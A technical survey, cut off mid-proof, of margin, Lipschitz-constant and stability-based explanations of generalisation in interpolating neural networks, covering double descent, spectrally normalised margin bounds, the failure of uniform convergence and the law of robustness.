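# Margin, Stability and Lipschitz Constants as Predictors of Generalisation in Interpolating Neural Networks, and the Evidence for Double Descent

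## What margin, stability, Lipschitz constant and double descent mean

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions agree with a set of labelled examples. Performance on a separate test set shows how well the network predicts labels for new inputs. The generalisation gap is the difference between test and training performance. An interpolating network fits its training set perfectly, or almost so (some studies accept 99% training accuracy), so its generalisation gap, measured in error, nearly equals its test error.

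Large neural networks routinely fit every training label and still predict new data well, although statisticians long took a perfect fit as a sign that a model had probably memorised chance patterns in the sample. One proposed explanation is that the networks that predict well have a large margin, meaning that their training points lie far from the boundary between classes, and a small Lipschitz constant, meaning that their output changes slowly as the input changes.

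### Why counting parameters does not explain generalisation

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the puzzle hard to ignore with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network, with 1,649,402 parameters for 50,000 training images, reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy without any of the usual measures against overfitting. They then replaced all the labels with random ones and trained the same network again. Training accuracy was still 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

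The two runs differed only in their labels, so the architecture, parameter count and optimiser cannot explain why one network had a gap of 14 percentage points and the other a gap of 90. Methods for reducing overfitting do not explain it either. Randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights together raised test accuracy to 89.05%, which was a useful gain, but accuracy was already good without them.

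Classical learning theory bounds the gap by the capacity of a model class, meaning how flexibly its functions can fit arbitrary labels. A class that can fit random labels has so much capacity that the bound rules out almost nothing. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) add an argument from noise in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Suppose training and test labels are both noisy, so that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new cases. An interpolating network has zero training error and a test error of at least q, so its gap is at least q however much data it is trained on. Therefore, no theorem guaranteeing that the gap vanishes as data grows can apply to it.

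Parameter count is a poor measure of capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall the textbook example of the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter, α, but infinite capacity. For any number n, there are n points that the family can split into two classes in every possible way, with a suitable α for each split. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) reports neural networks whose measured complexity eventually falls as parameters are added.

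*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the random-label result as evidence against bounds that use only the architecture, and lists margins and norms among the things a better bound must include. Margins and norms depend on the function that training found, so they can differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels.

### Double descent

The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which a network can fit its whole training set. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that as models grow, test error falls, rises to a peak near this threshold, and then falls again, typically below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent. They expected the threshold at about n × K parameters for n training examples and K classes, and confirmed this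 for a small network trained on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, where the threshold was at 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. The threshold also depends on the data and on how long training runs, and *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) describes a measure that reflects this by counting how many examples a given training procedure can fit. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) shows that wrong labels make the peak easier to see. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models.

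Belkin and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. At the threshold, essentially only one function in the class fits the data, and it may be far from smooth. A larger class contains many functions that pass through all the training points, some of them much smoother, and training tends to find those. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to this type of explanation because calling a function smooth or simple does not make it predict well, and they know of no theorem that links an individual function's simplicity to generalisation. The objection is fair, so any account based on margins and Lipschitz constants needs a measurable definition of "smooth" and a theorem or experiment that ties the measurement to test error.

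### Two margins

We denote the score function by g and the classifier it induces by f. With two classes, a single score is enough, and f predicts the class from the sign of g. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the prediction changes.

The output margin at an input x is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. For a two-class network with a single score g(x), it is |g(x)|. Some authors use the correct class instead of the predicted one, which makes the margin negative wherever the network is wrong. The two definitions agree on the training set of an interpolating network.

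The input margin at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Distance here means ordinary straight-line distance, between images as lists of pixel values. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, average the input margin over the data distribution and call the result class stability:

S(f) = average over x of min { ‖x − z‖ : f(z) ≠ f(x) }

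Strictly, this distance is an infimum, since the nearest such point may lie exactly on the boundary. The formula does not use the labels. A classifier that assigns every input to the same class has no boundary, so its class stability has no limit, even though the classifier is useless. High stability is informative only in a classifier that also fits the data, which is one reason to study it in interpolating networks.

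*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that a larger output margin need not mean a larger input margin, for example when the score varies rapidly near the boundary. The output margin takes only one evaluation of the network, while the input margin requires a search, but estimating the input margin from the output margin also requires some measure of how steeply the score changes.

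### Lipschitz constants, Jacobians and spectral norms

The Lipschitz constant L of a function g is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs. Equivalently, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define it, L is the smallest number for which

‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v.

The Lipschitz constant is a property of the score function. The classifier f has no finite Lipschitz constant unless it never changes its prediction, because its output jumps at the decision boundary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that people who speak of a "Lipschitz classifier" are referring to its score function.

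A local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio with the inputs confined to a region, or to the neighbourhood of one point. It cannot exceed the global constant and may be far smaller. Some architectures allow only a local constant. For example, self-attention, the central component of transformers, in general has no finite global constant.

L can also be computed from derivatives. The Jacobian of g at x is the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to the input, and it describes how the outputs change when x changes slightly. For example, the score g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has the Jacobian (3, 4) everywhere. A step of length one in the steepest direction raises the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so L = 5. With several outputs, the size of the Jacobian is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second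 has spectral norm 3. On a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), L equals the largest Jacobian norm anywhere in the domain.

Nobody can check every input to a deep network, and Khromov and Singh (2023) note in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that computing L exactly is NP-hard, so researchers estimate lower and upper bounds. The largest Jacobian norm on a set of inputs, the sampled maximum, is a lower bound. The most common upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms, called the product bound. It is an upper bound because a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the usual activation functions have constant 1, and the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants.

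### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

A short argument joins the two margins. Take a two-class score g with Lipschitz constant L, an input x, and any input z that the classifier labels differently. The scores g(x) and g(z) lie on opposite sides of zero, or g(z) is zero, so the score changes by at least |g(x)| on the way from x to z. It can change by at most L for each unit of distance. Hence

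|g(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L ‖x − z‖, and so ‖x − z‖ ≥ |g(x)| / L.

This holds for every such z, including the nearest, so the input margin is at least the output margin divided by L. Von Berg and colleagues call the average of |g(x)|/L over the data normalised co-stability. By the same inequality, it never exceeds class stability.

With more than two classes, the argument applies to the difference between two scores. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, the difference between two of them can change by up to √2 times as much as the list does, so Brau and colleagues give the guaranteed distance as the output margin divided by √2·L. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that no better guarantee is possible from the margin and L alone, because this one is exact for some functions.

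A training set has two points, x = −1 with the negative label and x = 1 with the positive label, and the score is g(x) = 3x. The boundary is at 0, so each point has an input margin of 1. The output margin at each point is 3 and the Lipschitz constant L is 3, so the output margin divided by L is 1, which equals the input margin. Multiplying the score by 10 raises both the output margin and L to 30. The ratio is still 1, and no prediction changes because 30x and 3x always have the same sign.

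Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 does the same in a real network, so an output margin or a Lipschitz constant quoted alone may reflect only scale. Training also changes the scale. Khromov and Singh note that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, reaches its minimum only as the weights grow without limit. A network trained for longer may therefore have a larger margin and a larger L even if its boundary has hardly moved.

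The ratio is invariant to rescaling the score. Von Berg and colleagues describe it as invariant to "input rescaling", but rescaling the input does change it. Writing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 multiplies every distance, and therefore the ratio, by 255. Other changes to the score can also alter the ratio without changing any prediction, so the classifier does not determine the ratio. The last two scores below have the same boundary as 3x.

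| Score | Output margin at x = ±1 | L | Ratio | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 30x | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope 3 between −2 and 2, slope 30 outside | 3 | 30 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Slope 3 between −0.1 and 0.1, flat outside | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |

The score that steepens beyond ±2 equals 3x at both training points and everywhere between them. Its steep stretches lie outside the data but still set the global Lipschitz constant, so the ratio understates the distance tenfold. Using a local constant corrects this. If L_r bounds the steepness within distance r of x, the input margin is at least the smaller of r and |g(x)|/L_r. Within distance r = 1 of x = 1, the slope is 3, so the bound is again exactly 1.

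The flat score goes wrong for a different reason, which is that it climbs steeply at the boundary and then levels off. Khromov and Singh found something similar in a two-dimensional example with three classes, where their trained network was steepest near the decision boundary. The flat score also shows why it is dangerous to replace L with the largest slope in a sample. Its slope at both training points is zero, so the sampled maximum is zero and the "guaranteed" distance is infinite. Overestimating L makes the guaranteed distance shorter than necessary, but underestimating it can make the guarantee false.

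A large ratio, computed with the true L or an upper bound on it, proves that the boundary is far away, but a small ratio doesn't prove that it is close. The ratio equals the distance when the score is itself the distance to the boundary, with a minus sign on one side. Such a score has slope 1 almost everywhere, and ordinary training doesn't specifically encourage it.

### Three meanings of "stability"

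Class stability concerns how predictions change when the input changes. Learning theorists also use "stability" for two other properties, and papers on generalisation often mention all three close together.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, study how much a learned model changes when its training set changes. A learning algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the resulting model's loss by at most β for every possible input and label. Replacing an example then changes the loss by at most 2β. If β shrinks quickly enough as the training set grows, the generalisation gap shrinks too. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) notes that the classical form of this guarantee becomes meaningless when β is 1/√n or larger, where n is the number of training examples.

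Stability is a property of an algorithm, and it need not be related to how smoothly the learned function varies with its input. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same jagged function is stable in Bousquet and Elisseeff's sense, with β = 0, even though a tiny change in the input may flip its predictions. Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish their network trained on true labels from the one trained on random labels.

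The remaining meaning of stability concerns gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly moving the weights a step downhill on the training loss. A minimum of the loss is stable if weights that start close to it stay close. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 10, the factor is 0 and one step reaches the minimum. If λ is 30 instead, the factor is −2 and each step overshoots to twice the distance on the other side. The weights stay close only if ηλ is at most 2. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a stable minimum as one whose largest curvature is at most 2/η.

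That curvature is a common measure of sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights are perturbed slightly. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) shows that, in practice, sharpness climbs during training until it reaches the stability limit and then levels off. Sharpness concerns changes to the weights, while class stability concerns changes to the input, but the two are linked at least in networks with one hidden layer, where earlier work cited by Liang and colleagues found that a stable minimum implies a certain smoothness of the learned function. Liang and colleagues prove that this smoothness does little to ensure good predictions when inputs have many dimensions, because the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. In their networks, individual neurons carry large weights but respond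 to very few training points, so the loss stays flat around a function that predicts badly.

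## Generalisation bounds that divide the margin by a measure of steepness

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits a model's test error using only the model and its training data. Most bounds have the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term + allowance for an unlucky sample

and hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the n training examples. The training algorithm chooses its function after seeing the data, so theorists usually prove the inequality for every function in some class at once. They call this uniform convergence. For an interpolating network, nearly everything depends on the complexity term. If that term exceeds 1 the bound is vacuous, because no error rate is above 1 anyway.

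### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Toss a fair coin for each training example and write down a sign, ε = +1 or −1. Then find the function h in the class whose values agree best with the signs, and average that agreement over all possible tosses:

Rad = average over signs of max over h of (1/n) Σ εᵢ h(xᵢ)

A class containing a single function has complexity 0, because random signs agree with that function as often as they disagree. A class that can produce every pattern of +1s and −1s has complexity 1, the maximum. The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues shows that standard networks are close to this maximum, so a useful bound has to apply to a smaller class.

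Limiting the steepness of a class of functions bounds its Rademacher complexity, because functions that change slowly cannot follow random signs on many points. For example, if the vector w in a linear score w·x has length at most L, the score's Lipschitz constant is also at most L. If no input is longer than B, the Rademacher complexity of these scores on n training points is at most L·B/√n.

The margin comes in through the loss. The error of a prediction jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, which makes it awkward to analyse. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, therefore use the ramp loss. It is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 once the output margin of the correct class reaches a chosen threshold γ, with a straight line in between. That line has slope 1/γ, so going from scores to losses multiplies the complexity by roughly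 1/γ, and steepness ends up divided by margin. The standard inequality from which they start is

test error ≤ average ramp loss on the training set + 2·Rad(ramp losses) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is only 0.022.

### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett and colleagues prove their theorem for networks that alternate weight matrices A₁, …, A_d with fixed activation functions and have no biases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such network and every threshold γ > 0 satisfy

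test error ≤ R̂(γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ · R · ln W / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where R is the network's spectral complexity:

R = [ ∏ᵢ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖ ] × [ Σᵢ ( ‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖ )^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

R̂(γ) is the fraction of training examples whose output margin is at most γ. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs, so if every input has length B, ‖X‖/n equals B/√n. W is the largest dimension of any layer, including the input. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, so the formula gives a rate of growth, not an exact number.

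The first bracket in R is the product bound on the Lipschitz constant, where ‖Aᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of layer i and ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of its activation function. ρᵢ is 1 for ReLU, the common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second bracket corrects for how far each layer has moved from a reference matrix Mᵢ, which the user must choose before seeing the data. Zero is a simple choice, and the identity matrix suits residual networks, whose layers add a change to their input. The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows, each of which holds one unit's incoming weights.

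This correction can be very large. For example, a network might have five square layers of 1,024 units, each an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths. Every spectral norm is 1, so the first bracket is 1. With zero references, each row has length 1 and each layer's ‖·‖₂,₁ is 1,024, so the second bracket is 5^(3/2) × 1,024, or about 11,400. The network never lengthens a vector, so with 60,000 training inputs of length B, no output margin exceeds √2·B. The main term is then at least 11,400/(√2 × 245), or about 33, before any constants or logarithms, and doubling the width doubles it. The bound is therefore vacuous even though the network could hardly be less steep without shrinking its inputs.

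The proof replaces an infinite class of networks with a finite list, called a cover at scale ε if every network in the class, evaluated on the training inputs, is within ε of some entry. For a single layer, Bartlett and colleagues approximate the weight matrix by an average of a few simple matrices. The number needed depends on norms, not on the number of weights. The logarithm of the list's length is at most about ‖A‖₂,₁²‖X‖²/ε², times a logarithm of the layer's dimensions.

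They then work through the layers in order. Swapping a layer's matrix for its nearest entry introduces a small error, and each later layer can multiply that error by at most ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖, which is why the bound contains a product of spectral norms. Combining the layers' lists gives a cover of the whole network, whose log-length is the sum of the layers' log-lengths. Finally, a classical formula (Dudley's entropy integral) combines the sizes of the covers at all scales to bound the Rademacher complexity, which goes into the inequality above.

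Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if a class of networks restricts only the product of spectral norms, its Rademacher complexity grows at least in proportion to that product, so this part of their result is unavoidable. Their lower bound doesn't contain the correction factor, so a better analysis might still reduce that factor.

### Why only the ratio matters

Doubling every weight matrix in a ten-layer ReLU network without biases changes neither its predictions nor R/γ. Each spectral norm doubles, so their product grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With zero reference matrices, the correction factor contains only ratios of norms and stays the same, so R also grows by a factor of 1,024. The final scores and output margins grow by the same factor, because ReLU turns a doubled input into a doubled output and each layer therefore contributes another factor of 2.

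*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with γ alone in the denominator could not be valid, because anyone could shrink it by scaling up the weights. Including the product of the layers' spectral norms cancels this effect, but only when whole matrices are scaled. A layer's spectral norm can also double because the layer stretches a single direction more strongly. If the training inputs do not vary in that direction, the product doubles while the margins stay the same, and the bound gets needlessly worse.

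### Margins under true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested the ratio on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, after removing its normalisation and regularisation. They trained it by plain stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms was higher with random labels, and during training it rose along with the gap between test and training error. It kept rising after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth.

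The raw output margins on the training set had similar distributions for the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels. After division by R‖X‖/n, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels. These normalised margins were also far larger on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels, in line with the network's high test error on CIFAR-100. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, made no visible difference to the normalised margins.

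They also found that random noise changed 5.86% of the predictions for the 100 lowest-margin images but only 0.04% for the highest-margin images, so within one network the output margin does indicate something about distance to the boundary.

These experiments compare a few very different tasks, and epochs of a single run. Distinguishing true labels from random ones is an easy test because the generalisation gaps differ so much. The experiments don't show whether one can use the ratio to pick the better of two networks that both predict well.

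### Bounds from the input margin

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) begins with the input margin rather than the weights. Suppose that every training point lies more than γ from the decision boundary, and cover the input space with balls of radius γ/2. Any two points in the same ball are at most γ apart, so a new input that shares a ball with a training point gets the same prediction. A new input can be misclassified only if its ball contains no training point or contains more than one true class. A general theorem on robust algorithms then gives a generalisation bound that depends on the number of balls.

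If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface within the input space, the number of balls is at most (2C/γ)^k, where C describes the surface, and the generalisation gap is at most about

√( 2 ln 2 · K · (2C/γ)^k / n )

for K classes. Depth and width do not appear, but the dimension of the data does, as an exponent. With k = 12, halving the margin multiplies the bound by 2⁶ = 64, and it takes 4,096 times as many examples to compensate. The theorem also depends on the smallest margin in the training set, so one badly placed example can ruin it. Class stability, on which von Berg and colleagues build their theorems about network size, averages the input margin instead.

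Sokolić and colleagues bound a deep network's input margin from below by dividing a score by the largest Jacobian norm near the training point. This is the local version of dividing the output margin by the Lipschitz constant L. Their score multiplies the output margin by √2 when it should divide by √2, so the distances they guarantee are twice as large as they should be. The error affects only the constants, and their argument still links good generalisation to small Jacobians around the training points rather than everywhere.

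### Replacing the worst-case slope with an average

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, measure steepness with an average. Geometric complexity is the mean, over the data, of the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the sum of its squared entries). It is unaffected by steep regions away from the data, which can increase the Lipschitz constant.

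Their bound requires the data distribution to satisfy a Poincaré inequality: for every function u, the variance of u must be at most ρ times the average of its squared gradient. This rules out data in separate clusters, because a function could take a different constant value on each cluster and so have variance without any slope. For two classes, their theorem bounds the test error by

R̂(γ) + 12√π · (a₂ + √(a₁ρ/δ)) / (γn) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n),

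where a₁ limits the geometric complexity and a₂ the size of the average score.

The theorem cannot be true for networks in general. A counterexample uses random labels and a score that is zero except for a narrow spike at each training point, with height +1 or −1 to match the label. In ten dimensions, a spike of radius r has slope 1/r but fills a volume proportional to r¹⁰, so it adds only about r⁸ to the average squared slope. Narrow enough spikes therefore fit every label with margin 1 and almost no geometric complexity. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.1, the theorem would bound the test error by about 0.04, but the spikes predict new labels no better than chance. The proof bounds one function's value at one random input, then wrongly applies that bound to all functions and all training inputs at once.

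The spikes have a huge Lipschitz constant, so a bound that uses the worst-case slope correctly gives no guarantee for them. An average slope can miss memorisation in small regions, so any theorem based on it needs some further restriction on the network. The experiments of Munn and colleagues do not depend on such a theorem. In a ResNet-18, a standard residual network, geometric complexity rose with the gap between test and training error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with both true and random labels. Dividing geometric complexity by the margin again cancelled most of its growth during training.

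### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers such as *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still start from the ratio of spectral complexity to margin, but some recent bounds depend less on the product of spectral norms. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) uses the observation that trained weight matrices often have approximately low rank, meaning that they act on only a few independent directions. In its bound on the squared gap, the product of norms is raised to the power 2p/(p + 2), where p can be chosen separately for each layer. When p is near 0, the bound depends very little on the product and depends on the rank instead.

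The number of examples needed is then of order width × rank × depth², ignoring logarithmic factors. For five layers of width 1,024, that is about 26 million at full rank and 256,000 at rank 10, which is still more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. Ledent and colleagues describe the earlier norm-based bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins".

For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) reports bounds below 1 even when the networks are highly overparameterised. The bounds depend on how far the weights moved from their initial values, and only logarithmically on the width. Matching lower bounds on the Rademacher complexity show that this part of the analysis is tight up to a constant. For deep networks, *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) constructs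 a case where its own bound is exponentially smaller than a spectral bound, but it compares only the two bounds, not the actual generalisation gaps.

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, multiply a Lipschitz constant by a term that shrinks with sample size, and does so faster when the network's internal representations have few dimensions. Their theorem assumes that the model was fixed before the sample was drawn, which is true of a test set but not of the training set. It therefore cannot explain why fitting the training data leads to good predictions. For bounded losses on a fresh test set, an elementary inequality already gives a 1/√n rate without a Lipschitz constant.

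### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound that is far too large can still be informative if it falls when test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this by varying the number of training examples, n. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had an output margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43. The product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a closely related bound both grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With four times the data, test error falls by almost half while both bounds rise by a factor of about 2.6 or more.

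The size of the effect depends on the training procedure, and the bounds improved with larger batches. But the effect still occurred with the margin fixed at 10 and with larger values of γ.

### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that the problem is uniform convergence itself. In their simplest example, each input has a few signal coordinates and N noise coordinates. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is Gaussian with variance 32/N in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier's weights start at zero and are updated by one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

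The classifier's weights therefore contain 2nu in the signal coordinates and a sum of memorised noise vectors in the other coordinates. The signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to the margin of every example. The noise contributes about 32 on a training example, because that example's own noise vector is part of the sum. On a new example, the noise contributes little, because the memorised noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to the new example's noise vector. With N = 1,000n, this contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 new inputs.

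| Example | From signal | From noise | Output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Fresh | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training, with noise negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

Uniform convergence fails because of the result in the last row. Negating the noise in every training example produces a data set that the classifier gets entirely wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this data set was as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence allows a small fraction δ of unlucky data sets to be excluded, but the same ones must be excluded for every classifier. Whichever are excluded, some classifier's negated data set remains, and on it the classifier has error 1 while its test error is almost 0. The best possible uniform bound is therefore close to 1, even for a class that contains only the classifiers that this algorithm produces.

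The example also shows how memorised noise can inflate the ratio. The weight vector has length 6√n, so the training margin divided by the Lipschitz constant is 36/(6√n), or 6/√n. On fresh examples the ratio is only about 0.67/√n, because memorised noise supplies most of the training margin. With inputs of length √32, the linear Rademacher bound is about 1.9 regardless of n.

Nagarajan and Kolter found something similar in a trained network. They placed two classes on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. Test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, because its boundary bulged outwards around each training example. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*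 (2021) explains that the move leaves the data distribution unchanged if the classes are equally common, so the same argument applies. At least in the direction of the other sphere, the original training points had larger input margins than typical new points.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge two limits of their proof. It concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can fall below or rise above test error. Existing methods prove bounds of this kind, but a guarantee only requires that test error not be much higher than training error. The proof also does not rule out that such bounds could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

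### Replies to the objection

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) still uses uniform convergence, but to bound the generalisation gap of a surrogate, a simpler predictor close to the learned one. It then accounts separately for the differences between the two predictors. In overparameterised linear regression, the surrogate is what the algorithm would have learned from labels without noise. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the training data is enough to produce a suitable surrogate. The approach depends on finding such a surrogate, which is much harder for a deep network than for a linear one.

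Another option is to ignore functions that do not fit the sample. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves a uniform bound over only the low-norm linear functions that interpolate the training data. A classifier paired with its negated data set no longer weakens such a bound, because it doesn't fit that set. For Gaussian data, the result explains why some regression models predict well after fitting noisy labels exactly.

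Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, stay closest to the margin explanation. They study the linear problem above and a nonlinear one that a two-layer network can learn. If the signal is strong enough, every classifier whose normalised margin is only slightly below the largest possible has almost no test error. But a classifier with half the largest margin may fail completely.

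In the linear example, the largest possible normalised margin is about 6/√n. A classifier that uses only the memorised noise and ignores the signal reaches 5.66/√n, 94% of the maximum, but is right only half the time on new data. No bound that shrinks smoothly as the margin grows can separate this classifier from the one with the largest margin, and Glasgow and colleagues prove that classical margin bounds fail in this regime. Their positive result depends on how close the margin is to the best achievable on the same data, which neither the margin nor the Lipschitz constant measures.

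### What a loose bound can support

The formula for a vacuous bound may still rank models by test error, even though the bound guarantees nothing about that error. If two networks have bounds of 500 and 1,000, the first may well have the lower test error. The theorem does not imply this, since both bounds hold whichever network has the lower error, so the ranking is a hypothesis to test by experiment. Bartlett and colleagues used their formula this way, to compare margin distributions rather than to certify an error rate.

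Such rankings have a mixed record so far. R/γ correctly separates true labels from random ones. But when the amount of data varies, it ranks networks trained on more data as worse even though their test error is lower, at least in Nagarajan and Kolter's small-batch training. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes that norm-based bounds sometimes correlate negatively with generalisation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, found surprising failures among more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports that each of its 24 measures always ranked networks in the wrong order in at least one setting.

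## Theorems on how many parameters a robust interpolating network needs

A bound on the generalisation gap of smooth functions can also show that a network is not smooth. A network that interpolates noisy labels has a large gap, so it cannot belong to a class of smooth functions whose gaps are all small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) used this kind of reasoning in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* to work out how large a model must be before it can fit noisy data smoothly.

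### The law of robustness

Fitting n numbers generally takes about n adjustable parameters. Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting them smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the input.

Their labels are numbers between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, so that even for a known input x the label varies around its mean, with an average variance of σ². No function can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data. A model fits below the noise level if its mean squared error on the training set is at most σ² − ε for some ε > 0. Under three conditions, with high probability every such function f in a class with p parameters has a Lipschitz constant of

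L(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms.

"Robust" here means having a Lipschitz constant L of order 1 when inputs have length of order 1. With about n parameters, L must be of order √d. Reducing L to order 1 takes about nd parameters. Between these two sizes, quadrupling the number of parameters p halves the smallest possible L.

One condition is noise, because without it the class could contain a smooth function that is right everywhere, and no minimum size would follow. Another is that the parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and that a small change to them changes the output only slightly at every input. The last condition, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs.

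### Isoperimetry

A distribution of inputs satisfies c-isoperimetry if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

P( |f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) ) for every t ≥ 0.

Under such a distribution, a smooth function of many variables takes almost the same value at almost every input. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 1, the function differs from its mean by 0.1 or more on fewer than one input in a million. Examples of such distributions are a Gaussian with variance 1/d in each coordinate and the uniform distribution on a sphere.

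A smooth function is almost constant on a single isoperimetric distribution, so such a distribution is a poor model of data whose classes, such as cats and dogs, a smooth function can separate. Bubeck and Sellke therefore also allow mixtures of these distributions, which could have one component for each class. A smooth function can then be almost constant within each component but take different values on different components. Whether real images have this structure is an open question.

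### The proof in three steps

The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the function must fit every label exactly.

The first step concerns a single function f, fixed before the data are drawn. At least one of the values +1 and −1 is at distance 1 or more from the mean of f. By isoperimetry, f takes that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the labels have that value, so the probability that f fits all n points is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

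The second step is a union bound, which adds up these probabilities over a class of N functions. The probability that any of them fits the data is at most

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/log N).

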